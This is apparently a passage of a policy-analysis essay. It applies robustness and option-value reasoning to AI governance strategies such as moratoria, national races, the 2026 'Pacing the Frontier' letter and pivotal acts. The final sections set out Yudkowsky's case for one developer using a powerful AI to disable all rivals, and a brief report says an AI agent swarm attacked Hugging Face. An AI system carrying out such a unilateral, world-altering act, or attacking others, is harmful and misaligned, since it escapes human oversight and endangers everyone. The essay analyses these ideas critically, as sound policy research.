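Planners can also test a measure against rival strategies instead of rival futures. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compare nine "strategic visions", or broad views of how to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely. The visions differ over how much governments should be involved, how centralised development should be, and how states should relate to one another. The paper rates each vision for feasibility and for how well it handles three risks: a takeover by AI systems with bad goals, a war caused by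 competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. It then considers which policy objectives each vision supports.

Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the visions, but a larger American lead over China looks less valuable in those that try to preserve an international balance of power. This fits the charge fairly well, because cybersecurity, the less contentious objective, has broader support than a lead that could change which state shapes the future of AI.

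But planners can agree on a measure that isn't robust to uncertainty about the facts. Supporters of a US national project may want better security so that China can't steal the project's models, while supporters of a moratorium may want it so that nobody can steal a banned model. Their agreement makes the measure easier to pass, but it doesn't show that better security would prevent a catastrophe if AI turned out to be hard to control.

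Counting the visions that support an objective also ignores how much the objective would achieve. Suppose one measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points under each of the nine visions, while another would cut it by 20 points under three of them and raise it by 1 point under the other six. A planner who looks only for consensus would choose the first measure, because all nine visions support it and only three support the second. But if the visions are equally likely to be the right one, the second measure would cut the risk by 6 points on average, three times as much as the first.

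Delaney and colleagues look for consensus, but they also set out the "cruxes" on which the choice of vision depends, such as how quickly AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. A planner can use these to make a contested objective conditional, for example by pursuing a larger American lead only if the evidence on the cruxes favours a vision that needs one.

### Does every decisive move fail somewhere?

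Most published comparisons suggest that decisive moves do badly in at least some futures. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares cooperative development, the pursuit of a strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. It varies how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment). Each strategy does well in only some combinations of the two.

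Some people deny that this counts against a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines four possible trajectories. In the first, states build an "off switch" and later halt frontier development. In the others, the United States races to build superintelligence, governments leave companies mostly to themselves, or countries hold one another back through threats of sabotage. MIRI's researchers judge that every trajectory except the first carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. People who agree will give little weight to futures in which AI is easy to control, so they will not be much troubled that a halt does badly there.

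Even planners who do give those futures weight can prepare for a halt without committing to one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an approach in which states first build an off switch by working together to develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI later. This could eventually lead to a moratorium. If AI turns out to be easy to control, states would have lost much less by building the ability to halt than by halting, provided that nobody misused that ability.

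The second step of the charge is therefore fairly convincing about making decisive moves, but much less convincing about preparing for them. A robust strategy can include preparing for a decisive move even if screening rules out making it today.

### The sufficiency problem

The last step of the charge is harder to answer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent and a planner has five common measures, each of which removes 15 per cent of whatever risk remains. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the initial risk, *r* the share that each measure removes and *n* the number of measures, the remaining risk is:

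*R*<sub>*n*</sub> = *R*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The five measures cut the risk from 40 per cent to about 18 per cent. That is a large improvement, but if the target is 5 per cent, the planner would need thirteen measures of this size, or five that each removed about 34 per cent of the remaining risk.

These figures are invented and may well be too generous. They depend on every new measure being as effective as the last, but security, government testing and whistleblower protections may prevent some of the same accidents. If each measure is half as effective as the one before, the five together reduce the risk only to about 29 per cent.

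Common measures may also be unable to remove some of the risk. Suppose half of the original 40 points come from a future in which AI is hard to control, states are racing, and these measures do nothing. The risk then cannot fall below 20 per cent, however many of them the planner adds, and even thirteen would leave it at about 22 per cent. The number of measures matters less here than whether any of them works in the worst future, and a planner who sees that a strategy does acceptably on average can miss the fact that none does.

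But even if common measures are not enough, a single-endgame bet may not be better. A bet that reduces the risk to 5 per cent if it succeeds and leaves it at 40 per cent if it fails would need about a 64 per cent chance of success to match the five original measures on average. Most people think a worldwide moratorium is much less likely than that. Planners who care only about reaching 5 per cent would choose the bet anyway, because it has some chance of getting there and the five measures have none. The argument therefore depends partly on whether reducing the risk to 18 per cent, as the five measures do, counts as a success.

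Common measures also make it easier for a later decisive move to succeed. A move would have to remove 87.5 per cent of the risk to cut it from 40 per cent to 5 per cent on its own, but only about 72 per cent after the five measures. A move that removed 75 per cent would therefore reach the target only in combination with the measures. So planners who think a decisive move will be necessary still have reason to support common measures, unless those measures use up money or attention that the move needs.

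Governments may also adopt a measure too late or on too small a scale. The European Commission has proposed a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by simplifying permits, much as the Centre for Future Generations recommends. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *AI Preparedness*, welcomed the simpler permits but feared the proposal was "too little, too late", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. The Commission expects the expansion to need €200 billion by 2036. Juijn said the largest American cloud companies were spending that much every quarter in 2026.

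### When buying time works

Defenders of robust strategies reply that common measures buy time and capacity for a larger step later.

At least some of the common measures provide what a larger step would need. After an expert workshop in February 2026, The Future Society's *Research and Insights* listed three requirements for enforceable "red lines" on AI: agreed thresholds, infrastructure to verify compliance, and diplomatic coalitions. The Centre for Future Generations recommends work on all three. It wants Europe to develop verification technology, form partnerships with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, and promote its code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global baseline. These steps would not stop a dangerous project, but governments would find it very hard to enforce a red line without something like them.

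Whether the reply succeeds depends first on timing. Let *W* be the number of years until it is too late to act, and *P* the number of years it would take to prepare the larger step from scratch. If common measures delay the danger by *d* years and shorten the preparation by *s* years, the larger step will be ready in time only if:

*W* + *d* ≥ *P* − *s*

For example, if four years are left and the preparation takes seven, common measures must together make up the other three. If they make up only two, they will have been useful, but the larger step will still come too late.

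Governments often need years to build capacity. The Centre reports that permits for a European data centre can take more than four years, and permits and grid connections for a new power plant five to nine. Advice can be slow too, as when the Dutch government's scientific council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI. The Centre itself says that in a Takeoff, Europe could not build the necessary capacity fast enough and would need to have it already.

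Some popular measures may even bring the danger closer. More data centres, for instance, could give governments more control over AI development but also speed it up, so *d* could be negative.

Capacity also helps only if someone is willing to use it. The Centre notes that governments benefit from hiring AI experts only if those experts have some authority over decisions. Likewise, a system built to verify a treaty would have nothing to verify if the United States and China refused to sign it.

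Common measures can also weaken political pressure for a larger step. The Centre argues that research to protect AI models against misuse would reduce pressure for restrictive rules. It sees this as an advantage because Europe could keep using open models, but it is a drawback for planners who expect strict rules to be necessary. If modest safeguards prevent small accidents that would have alarmed voters, governments may have less support for acting, even if they have more capacity to act.

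The reply is therefore strongest when AI progress is slow enough for governments to prepare, the measures build the specific capacity that a larger step would need, and decision-makers have agreed in advance what would trigger that step. It is weak when planners assume that general improvements today will make bold action possible later.

### Expert scores and computer models

A computational robustness analysis of AI endgames might show how far the charge of timidity is correct, but nobody appears to have published one. RAND's researchers tested a Californian water plan in 200 simulated futures, whereas comparisons in AI governance still rest on judgement. The Centre for Future Generations says it relied on expert opinion instead of quantitative modelling, and Delaney and colleagues describe their overall ratings of the nine visions as subjective.

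This is reasonable when there are only a few futures to consider. Convergence Analysis notes in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* that planners can evaluate strategies by reasoning alone when they have few scenarios, but need more complicated methods when they have many. Some people have sketched what a model of AI governance might contain, but the sketches don't include results. The model's uncertain inputs could include the pace of progress and the number of secret laboratories, and its policies could include licensing and chip monitoring.

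The main obstacle is that nobody has a tested model of how a treaty or a national project would change the chance of catastrophe. An engineer can calculate a water shortage from rainfall, demand and storage, but a model of AI endgames would have to rely on guesses at nearly every step. Running it thousands of times would not improve the guesses, though it could show which ones matter most, as RAND's work on terrorism insurance did.

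A model would also make its assumptions explicit and apply them consistently, which expert scoring does not always do. The Centre's summary and scorecards give six options the top urgency rating, including hiring AI experts and research to protect models against misuse. In its conclusion, the Centre again calls six options very urgent, but then discusses simpler digital regulation and stronger semiconductor leverage in place of those two.

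A more serious problem is that scoring options separately can hide how well they work together. Suppose the risk is again 40 per cent. A halt without verification would cut it by only 2 points because states would cheat, verification without a halt would cut it by 3, and safety research would cut it by 5. But a halt with verification might cut it by 30. Evaluators who score each option separately will rank safety research first and may drop the other two before anyone considers them together.

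The Centre acknowledges that its method does not capture how one option's value depends on another. It required the final options to reinforce one another, but its evaluators scored them individually. Planners could correct for this without a computer model by scoring whole packages of options, including plans that begin with preparation and move to a halt only under stated conditions.

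## Whether robustness analysis can recommend a decisive, irreversible move

Preparing now and acting later is worthwhile only if the planner will know more later and will still be able to act. If both are true, there is a good case against taking any irreversible step early. But if the planner will no longer be able to act later, waiting is also irreversible, and there can be a good case for acting early.

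### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and the future benefits are uncertain.

Suppose that logging a forest is worth 60, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. A planner who has to decide today will log, because preservation is worth only 50 on average. A planner who can wait for the answer will preserve the forest if it is worth 100 and log it otherwise, which is worth 80 on average. If *L* is the value of logging, *P* the value of preservation and E the average over the possibilities, then:

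option value = E[max(*L*, *P*)] − max(*L*, E[*P*]) = 80 − 60 = 20

The planner should wait as long as the delay lowers the payoff by less than 20, because logging the forest can't be undone and waiting still allows it later. This reasoning doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk.

Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, and called it the "irreversibility effect". He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average, and treat that average as certain, take irreversible steps too readily.

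### When waiting is irreversible too

Unlike the forest, an opportunity to change the course of AI may disappear while the planner thinks. A state could lose its lead, copies of a dangerous model could spread, or AI systems could become too capable for anyone to stop.

Suppose a bold, irreversible move is worth 80 if it is right and 10 if it is wrong, with even odds. If the planner waits and learns which is true while the move is still possible, they can make it if it is right and otherwise use a fallback worth 40. If the move stops being possible before they learn, the result is 20 whether or not the move was right.

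| | Move right, window stays open | Move right, window closes | Move wrong, window stays open | Move wrong, window closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

Acting now is worth 45 on average. If *p* is the chance that the window stays open, waiting is worth:

60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 40*p*

Waiting is therefore better only if *p* is above 0.625. If the window has a 10 per cent chance of closing each year, waiting four years to learn the truth is still better, but waiting five is not. At 20 per cent a year, the limit is two years.

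These figures assume that the truth always emerges in time. If it does so only with probability *r*, a planner who still doesn't know will make the bold move anyway, since 45 is better than the fallback's 40. Waiting then beats acting now only if:

*p* > 25 / (25 + 15*r*)

With an even chance of learning the truth, waiting makes sense only if the window has at least a 77 per cent chance of staying open. There is no reason to wait if the planner will learn nothing.

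The example also assumes that the window is equally likely to close whether the move is right or wrong. That may overstate the value of waiting in the case of AI, because the developments that would show a halt to be necessary might also make it impossible. Suppose the window has a 50 per cent chance of staying open if the move is right and a 90 per cent chance if it is wrong. Waiting is then worth only 44, slightly less than acting, even though the average chance of 70 per cent is well above the limit, because the window is more likely to close when the planner needs it.

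A planner who can make a bold move reversible, for example by giving a moratorium an expiry date, has less reason to delay it. If the planner could undo a mistaken move and get 35 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 57.5, and waiting would be better only if the window was at least 94 per cent likely to stay open.

### What the robustness criteria recommend

Those calculations use probabilities, which a planner under deep uncertainty may not have. Without them, a planner who looks only at worst cases will wait, because the worst result of waiting is 20 and the worst result of acting is 10. A planner who uses minimax regret will instead make the bold move. The maximum regret from acting is 30 points, when the move is wrong and the fallback was available, compared with 60 from waiting, when the move was right and the window has closed. Acting would still have the lower maximum regret if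 a mistaken move were worth nothing.

The planner may instead have only a rough range for *p*, the chance of the window staying open. If the range is 40 to 80 per cent, waiting is worth between 36 and 52, while acting now is worth 45 throughout. Acting has the better worst-case average and the smaller worst-case regret (7 points against 9), and it is the better choice over 56 per cent of the range. If the range is 50 to 90 per cent, acting still has the better worst-case average, but waiting has the smaller worst-case regret and is better over most of the range.

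Robustness analysis recommends a decisive, irreversible move when the planner stands to lose more by missing the chance than by making a mistake, and when the chance may well not last.

### A lake and a national climate plan

A lake polluted by farm fertiliser is a standard example of an irreversible threshold in environmental research. The lake can absorb some phosphorus, but beyond an unknown level it may suddenly turn murky and fill with algae, and it may stay that way even if the farms clean up. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple simulation of such a lake to compare maximising expected utility, following the precautionary principle and choosing a robust strategy. They tested three versions of robustness, one of which was to keep options open, and represented the uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of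 a single one. Robust strategies did better than maximising expected utility when the uncertainty was deep, the possible damage was severe and the planner had a rich enough set of options.

Earlier work by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock helps explain why. According to *The Lake Problem*, which summarises this research, they found that people who maximise expected utility can cause the lake to collapse periodically if they are uncertain about the threshold. This can happen when each small increase in pollution brings a definite profit and only a slight chance of disaster.

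Thresholds can also make modest measures useless. Suppose pollution is heading for a level of 100, and the lake will collapse at some level between 40 and 90. A 5 per cent cut fails wherever the threshold is. A 30 per cent cut works only if the threshold is above 70. A cut of slightly more than 60 per cent works in every case, so a planner who wants a robust strategy has to choose a drastic cut. This cut prevents an irreversible collapse but can itself be reversed, since the farms can use more fertiliser once somebody finds out where the threshold is.

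Analysts will find such a strategy only if they include it among the candidates. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three methods on the same lake problem and found that solutions were more robust when robustness was part of the search for candidates. A method that first searches for strategies suited to one expected future, and only then tests them against others, may never produce the drastic cut. Helgeson similarly argues that climate planners will compare too narrow a set of options if they design them for the most likely futures and are overconfident about which those are.

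Robustness analysis supported large and costly early action in Costa Rica's National Decarbonization Plan. The plan was to cut emissions from transport, buildings, industry and farming over three decades, with much of the cost coming at the beginning. The Inter-American Development Bank reports that analysts calculated the plan's costs and benefits in 3,003 plausible futures, varying their assumptions about some 300 uncertainties and 47 other factors. More than 50 government agencies and other organisations helped to set up the simulations. The plan had a net cost in only 21 of those futures (22 by another published count), or less than 1 per cent. RAND reported a net benefit of $41 billion between 2020 and 2050.

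The analysts used Robust Decision Making, the method RAND applied to California's water. According to an earlier IDB description of the project, they would look for conditions in which the plan would cost more than it brought in, such as particular petrol prices, battery costs or a failed reform of the bus system. The government could then design the plan to be less vulnerable to them.

RAND's *Costa Rica Leads the Way in Cutting Carbon Emissions* presents the result as evidence that countries can make investments that "hold up, regardless of what future comes to pass". This claim is a little too strong given the 21 failures, though the number of failures doesn't measure how likely the plan is to fail. The plan's success also depended heavily on its side benefits. Cleaner transport saves energy and reduces accidents, traffic jams and air pollution, and these benefits don't depend on how bad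 climate change turns out to be.

A moratorium on advanced AI has few side benefits of that kind, since most of its value comes from preventing a catastrophe. Costa Rica can also adjust its plan over thirty years, and its emissions are too small for the plan to determine the future of the climate. Costa Rica's case is therefore weak support for a single irreversible step.

### Changing from one AI strategy to another

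*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* discusses three AI strategies and which other strategies each would leave available later. In *cooperative development*, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who deploy defensive AI widely. In a bid for *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies and races ahead. The third strategy is a global moratorium.

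| From | To cooperative development | To strategic advantage | To a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | – | Possible | Fairly straightforward, by tightening controls on frontier models |
| Strategic advantage | Very hard | – | Very hard |
| Moratorium | Possibly feasible, with a risk of sudden catch-up | Seems infeasible | – |

Cooperative development leaves the most choices open, which is one reason it is the default in this analysis where it can work. A bid for national advantage is hard to reverse because it makes rivals race harder and trust each other less. A state can start a race alone, but it needs its rivals' agreement to end one. A moratorium, by contrast, needs every major power's agreement to begin, and any of them can end it by cheating.

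This gives a planner a reason to try cooperation first and keep a race as a last resort. But the table shows only which changes are possible at some point, and some are possible only for a limited time. Suppose a state has a two-year lead in AI and spends three years trying to build a cooperative system. If its rivals catch up, it can still start a race, but it can no longer expect to win. Supporters of a national project can therefore use the window argument as easily as supporters of a moratorium can. The national project is the riskier bold move, though, because if it is wrong it may also destroy the chance of cooperation for everyone else.

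The table also treats tightening controls as a fairly easy route from cooperation to a moratorium. That depends on whether governments can see what developers are doing. If cooperation were built on voluntary promises, governments would have few controls to tighten.

It is easier to lift a moratorium than to stop a race, but the world may have changed by the time the moratorium ends. If governments halt only frontier research, chipmakers will keep improving their hardware. If the computing power available for training doubles each year during a four-year halt, developers will have sixteen times as much when it ends. They could then make the whole jump at once, whereas without the halt they would have gone through the doublings one at a time, with a chance to study the systems at each stage. Governments could avoid this by lifting the limits in steps, or by restricting chips as well, though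 that would make the moratorium more expensive and harder to negotiate.

### Preparing a move without making it

Besides acting now or simply waiting, the planner can wait while making sure that the move will be possible later. Helgeson notes that decision theorists usually want the possible worlds to be independent of the planner's actions. Here, though, whether the move remains possible depends partly on what the planner does now. Registering chips, training inspectors and agreeing on limits early would keep a moratorium possible for longer.

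Preparation can make waiting a better choice than an irreversible move today. In the window example, suppose an unprepared planner has only a 50 per cent chance of still being able to act when the truth emerges. Waiting is then worth 40 and acting now is worth 45, so acting now is better. Now suppose preparing takes away 3 points but raises the chance to 80 per cent. Waiting is then worth 52, or 49 after subtracting the 3 points, which is better than either original choice. Preparing is the best choice here as long as it takes away fewer than 7 points.

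### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a prominent proposal of this kind, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

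The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan (2026) that many signers don't want a pause but want to be able to pause later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

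The letter had 1,171 signatures in an early version and 1,324 by the count in Willison (2026). Those who signed include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. thezvi reports a breakdown by company from the evening of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
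| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Most employees did not sign, so the letter is better evidence about the senior researchers than about the workforce. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work.

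The letter has broad support partly because its requests are modest. Nolan calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and thezvi, who supports the letter, praises it for letting people sign without agreeing on how severe the danger is or whether the time to act has come. This is a sensible way to win support for preparation, but it means that the signatories have not agreed on what would justify using the tools, and they might well split if somebody proposed using them.

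One of them, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, also warned that pacing would work only if countries did it together and did it well, since "a bad implementation can make things worse" (quoted in Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

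### The official response

The letter's supporters had some access to the White House. The day after it was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace AI with officials there, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

The administration's public statements since then have been mostly unfavourable. In September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, said that companies worried about their own technology could stop without anyone forcing them, and that the government already had enough tools to deal with such problems. His remarks appear in 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Business Insider. A few days later, President Trump promised never to "stifle"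 AI and said of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reported both comments.

Kratsios is right that a company can stop by itself, and OpenAI delayed a model that same month over its researchers' safety concerns. But the signatories want to slow all frontier AI development, and one company's pause won't do that if its competitors carry on. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if they slow down together but whoever slows down alone loses. Kratsios's claim that the US government has enough tools has some support. Nolan reports that export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. But those measures restricted who could use finished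 models in the United States and abroad, and they wouldn't let the government check whether a Chinese company had stopped training a new one.

The United States and China took a first step towards shared tools in September, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares these to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were meant to prevent misunderstandings. The new measures have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel was still not working by mid-November, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials.

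Even with a working channel, governments would need information to share. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that no federal law requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise.

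The remaining time may also be short. According to 凤凰网, Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months, swarms of AI agents like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July might be able to take over the whole internet. He may be wrong, but if he is close to right, even well-funded preparation would have to move much faster than it has so far.

### Options that nobody uses

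Critics can object that governments may build the tools and then never use them. We can add this to the example. Let *u* be the chance that decision-makers make the move when it is right and the window is open, and suppose that if they don't, the result is 20, the same as if it had closed. Preparing and waiting is then worth:

25 + 24*u*

This equals 49 if they are certain to act and 37 if there is an even chance that they will. It is lower than the 45 from acting now when *u* is less than about 83 per cent.

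Planners can try to raise *u* by agreeing in advance what would trigger the move, and perhaps by publicly committing to it. They would have to persuade people with very different views. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that AI is "almost completely good", while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Some opponents worry instead that a government with the power to pause AI will use it too soon.

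But this objection is often weaker than critics think, because acting now also requires someone willing to act. If a president would refuse to use a finished verification system after clear evidence of danger, that president is unlikely to agree to a moratorium today, with weaker evidence and no system. In that case the bold move isn't available, and the planner should compare preparation with waiting unprepared. In the example, preparation is still better if *u* is above 62.5 per cent, assuming decision-makers would be certain to act if the planner waited unprepared. If they are equally unreliable in both cases, preparation is better as long as there is any chance that they will act.

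### Tools that serve domination

The other objection is that whoever can control the pace of AI development can also decide who may build it. A register of advanced chips could help inspectors verify a moratorium, but it could also help one country find and cut off its rivals' computing power. An agency that can halt a dangerous training run can also halt a political opponent's company. Work that planners intended for a moratorium could then support a bid for national advantage, the hardest of the three strategies to reverse.

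Some current institutions could develop toward either joint control or an American lead. In November the United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains, partly by cooperating against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groups, VOA reports. Stopping smuggling would be essential to a moratorium, but an agreement that leaves China out does more for the American lead than for joint control.

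Political control at home is also a concern. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the US testing agency, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the agency's independence. There may be good reasons for closer coordination, but political officials could have a motive to influence a test result that can hold back a company's product, and other countries would be unlikely to accept findings they thought the White House had shaped.

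In the example, preparation beats acting now by 4 points when decision-makers are certain to use it properly. A 10 per cent chance of a 40-point loss from abuse would cancel that advantage. Acting now also carries a risk of abuse, since someone would have to enforce the move.

The usual remedy is to require several governments to agree before anyone can use the tools, but this can also prevent their proper use. Suppose each government, independently of the others, has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a justified move and a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse. The last column gives the value of preparing and waiting, compared with 45 for acting now:

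| Who must agree | Chance of justified use | Chance of abuse | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government alone | 90% | 10% | 42.6 |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% | 44.0 |
| All of three | 73% | 0.1% | 42.5 |
| Any two of three | 97% | 3% | 47.2 |

Only majority rule makes preparation worthwhile here, because it guards against both a single reckless government and a single reluctant one. But real governments are not independent, and allies might vote together to abuse the tools. The larger difficulty is that a majority could overrule the United States or China. If both insist on a veto, the second row applies, and preparing and waiting is worth slightly less than acting now.

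## Pivotal acts and the case for one large move

Preparing a halt that needs several governments' approval makes sense only if they can agree in time. Some people who work on AI risk expect that they won't, and conclude that a single actor will have to carry out a pivotal act. An AI Leviathan would be an example if the first developer to succeed set it up alone.

### What counts as pivotal

The term "pivotal act" comes from AI alignment research. *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas from the field, defines such acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers originally used "pivotal" for disasters on that scale too, but this left them without a clear word for actions that would secure a good outcome. By late 2021 they were using it only for good events that settle the outcome or make a good one far more likely.

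Arbital uses a deck of cards to illustrate how large a pivotal act must be. Someone deals until an ace appears, and the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. In the real world, using a limited AI to copy fifty researchers into software and run them at 10,000 times normal speed might qualify. In six months, each of them would have 5,000 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

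The definition is strict because people can claim that almost any project has some slight connection to the fate of humanity. Arbital gives the example of a researcher who wants a safety grant for a paper on lorry drivers who lose their jobs to AI. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an arms race.

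But this strictness can also mislead. Thirty measures that each raised the chance of survival by 1 percentage point would together do more good than one act that raised it by 20, yet a planner who looked only for pivotal acts would dismiss all thirty. Arbital accepts that nobody would need the category if they could reliably quantify each action's effect.

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force or even a single actor. A large increase in human intelligence might qualify, and a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Critics usually mean a narrower scenario in which one AI developer uses its own system to stop all the others.

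### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and MIRI has a later version on its website. Most of the essay explains why he expects the first developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, to lose control of it and kill everyone. Three of its premises lead to the pivotal act:

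1. Several developers will soon be able to build AI that could kill everyone, and unless something stops them, one of them will.
2. Only a very powerful intervention could stop them all.
3. No AI system able to make such an intervention is safe merely because it is weak.

He concludes that the first developers of AGI must get a dangerously powerful system to carry out one very large task correctly, while they still have few or no competitors. They must also succeed on the first attempt that matters, because a serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

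To support the first premise, Yudkowsky points out that suitable chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He estimates that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. An agreement among all the large developers to hold back would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

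The second premise is a reply to people who would build only weak, safe systems. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't prevent a less careful company from destroying the world six months later.

He argues for the third premise by saying that if a weak system could stop everyone else, people could probably already do so without it. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are, so they would need a system that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves. Such a system would be like a nuclear reactor core, safe only while its design kept it under control.

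Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is one that would deny every other developer the computing hardware it needs. He doesn't advocate this. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power required, and says he chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is too extreme for mainstream politics.

The third premise seems the weakest, because it depends on who is trying to act. It fits a company whose competitors are about as capable as it is. But a coalition of large states is far stronger than any AI company and could close the data centres without help from AI. These states lack agreement that the danger is real and a way to check on one another, and fairly weak AI systems might help with both. Yudkowsky scorns plans to use AI to improve public debate, which he thinks would not stop the next developer in time. He may be right, but his claim is a forecast about politics rather than a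 fact about what weak systems can do.

The first premise affects whether partial progress is worth anything. Suppose six developers can build such an AI, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is about 26 per cent, rising to 51 per cent if safety work makes three of them harmless. If each developer instead has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same work raises the chance of avoiding one only from one in a million to one in a thousand. Someone who believes the second set of numbers will naturally look for an act that stops everyone at once.

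### The baseline and the appetite for risk

Much of the dispute comes down to how likely people think survival is without a pivotal act. Let *b* be this baseline and *s* the chance that an attempted act succeeds. If a failed attempt means ruin, the attempt is worthwhile when:

*s* > *b*

The table shows how many percentage points an attempt adds to the chance of survival, or takes away from it:

| Baseline | Act with a 20% chance of success | Act with a 60% chance of success |
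|---|---|---|
| 5% | +15 | +55 |
| 10% | +10 | +50 |
| 50% | −30 | +10 |
| 80% | −60 | −20 |

Two people can therefore agree about everything an act involves, including its chance of success, and still disagree about whether to attempt it. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Those odds would be terrible to anyone who expected most futures to go well, but he would accept them because he thinks that almost everyone will otherwise die.

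A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the second of two posts by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch against pivotal acts, made the same point about variance. People who think doom is very likely may favour acts that make the outcome more variable, while people who are "a few bits more optimistic" may be much less keen. Each bit doubles the odds of survival, so a 10 per cent chance becomes about 18 per cent with one bit, 31 per cent with two and 47 per cent with three. An act with a 20 per cent chance of success is attractive if the chance of survival is otherwise 10 per cent, barely worthwhile if it is 18 per cent and a serious mistake if it is 31 per cent.

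Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, disliked this description. He said a pivotal act was like a specific key for a specific lock, not a desperate gamble. But if only one key fits, the baseline is close to zero, so his comparison is an extreme case of the same rule.

The rule changes if people can survive a failed attempt. Let *f* be the chance of survival after a failure. The attempt is then worthwhile when:

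*s* > (*b* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If a failed act would halve the chance of survival, someone who puts that chance at 50 per cent without the act should accept one with a success rate above 33 per cent, and someone who puts it at 10 per cent should accept one with a success rate above about 5 per cent. Acts that do less damage when they fail therefore appeal to both, though the pessimist still accepts a much lower chance of success.

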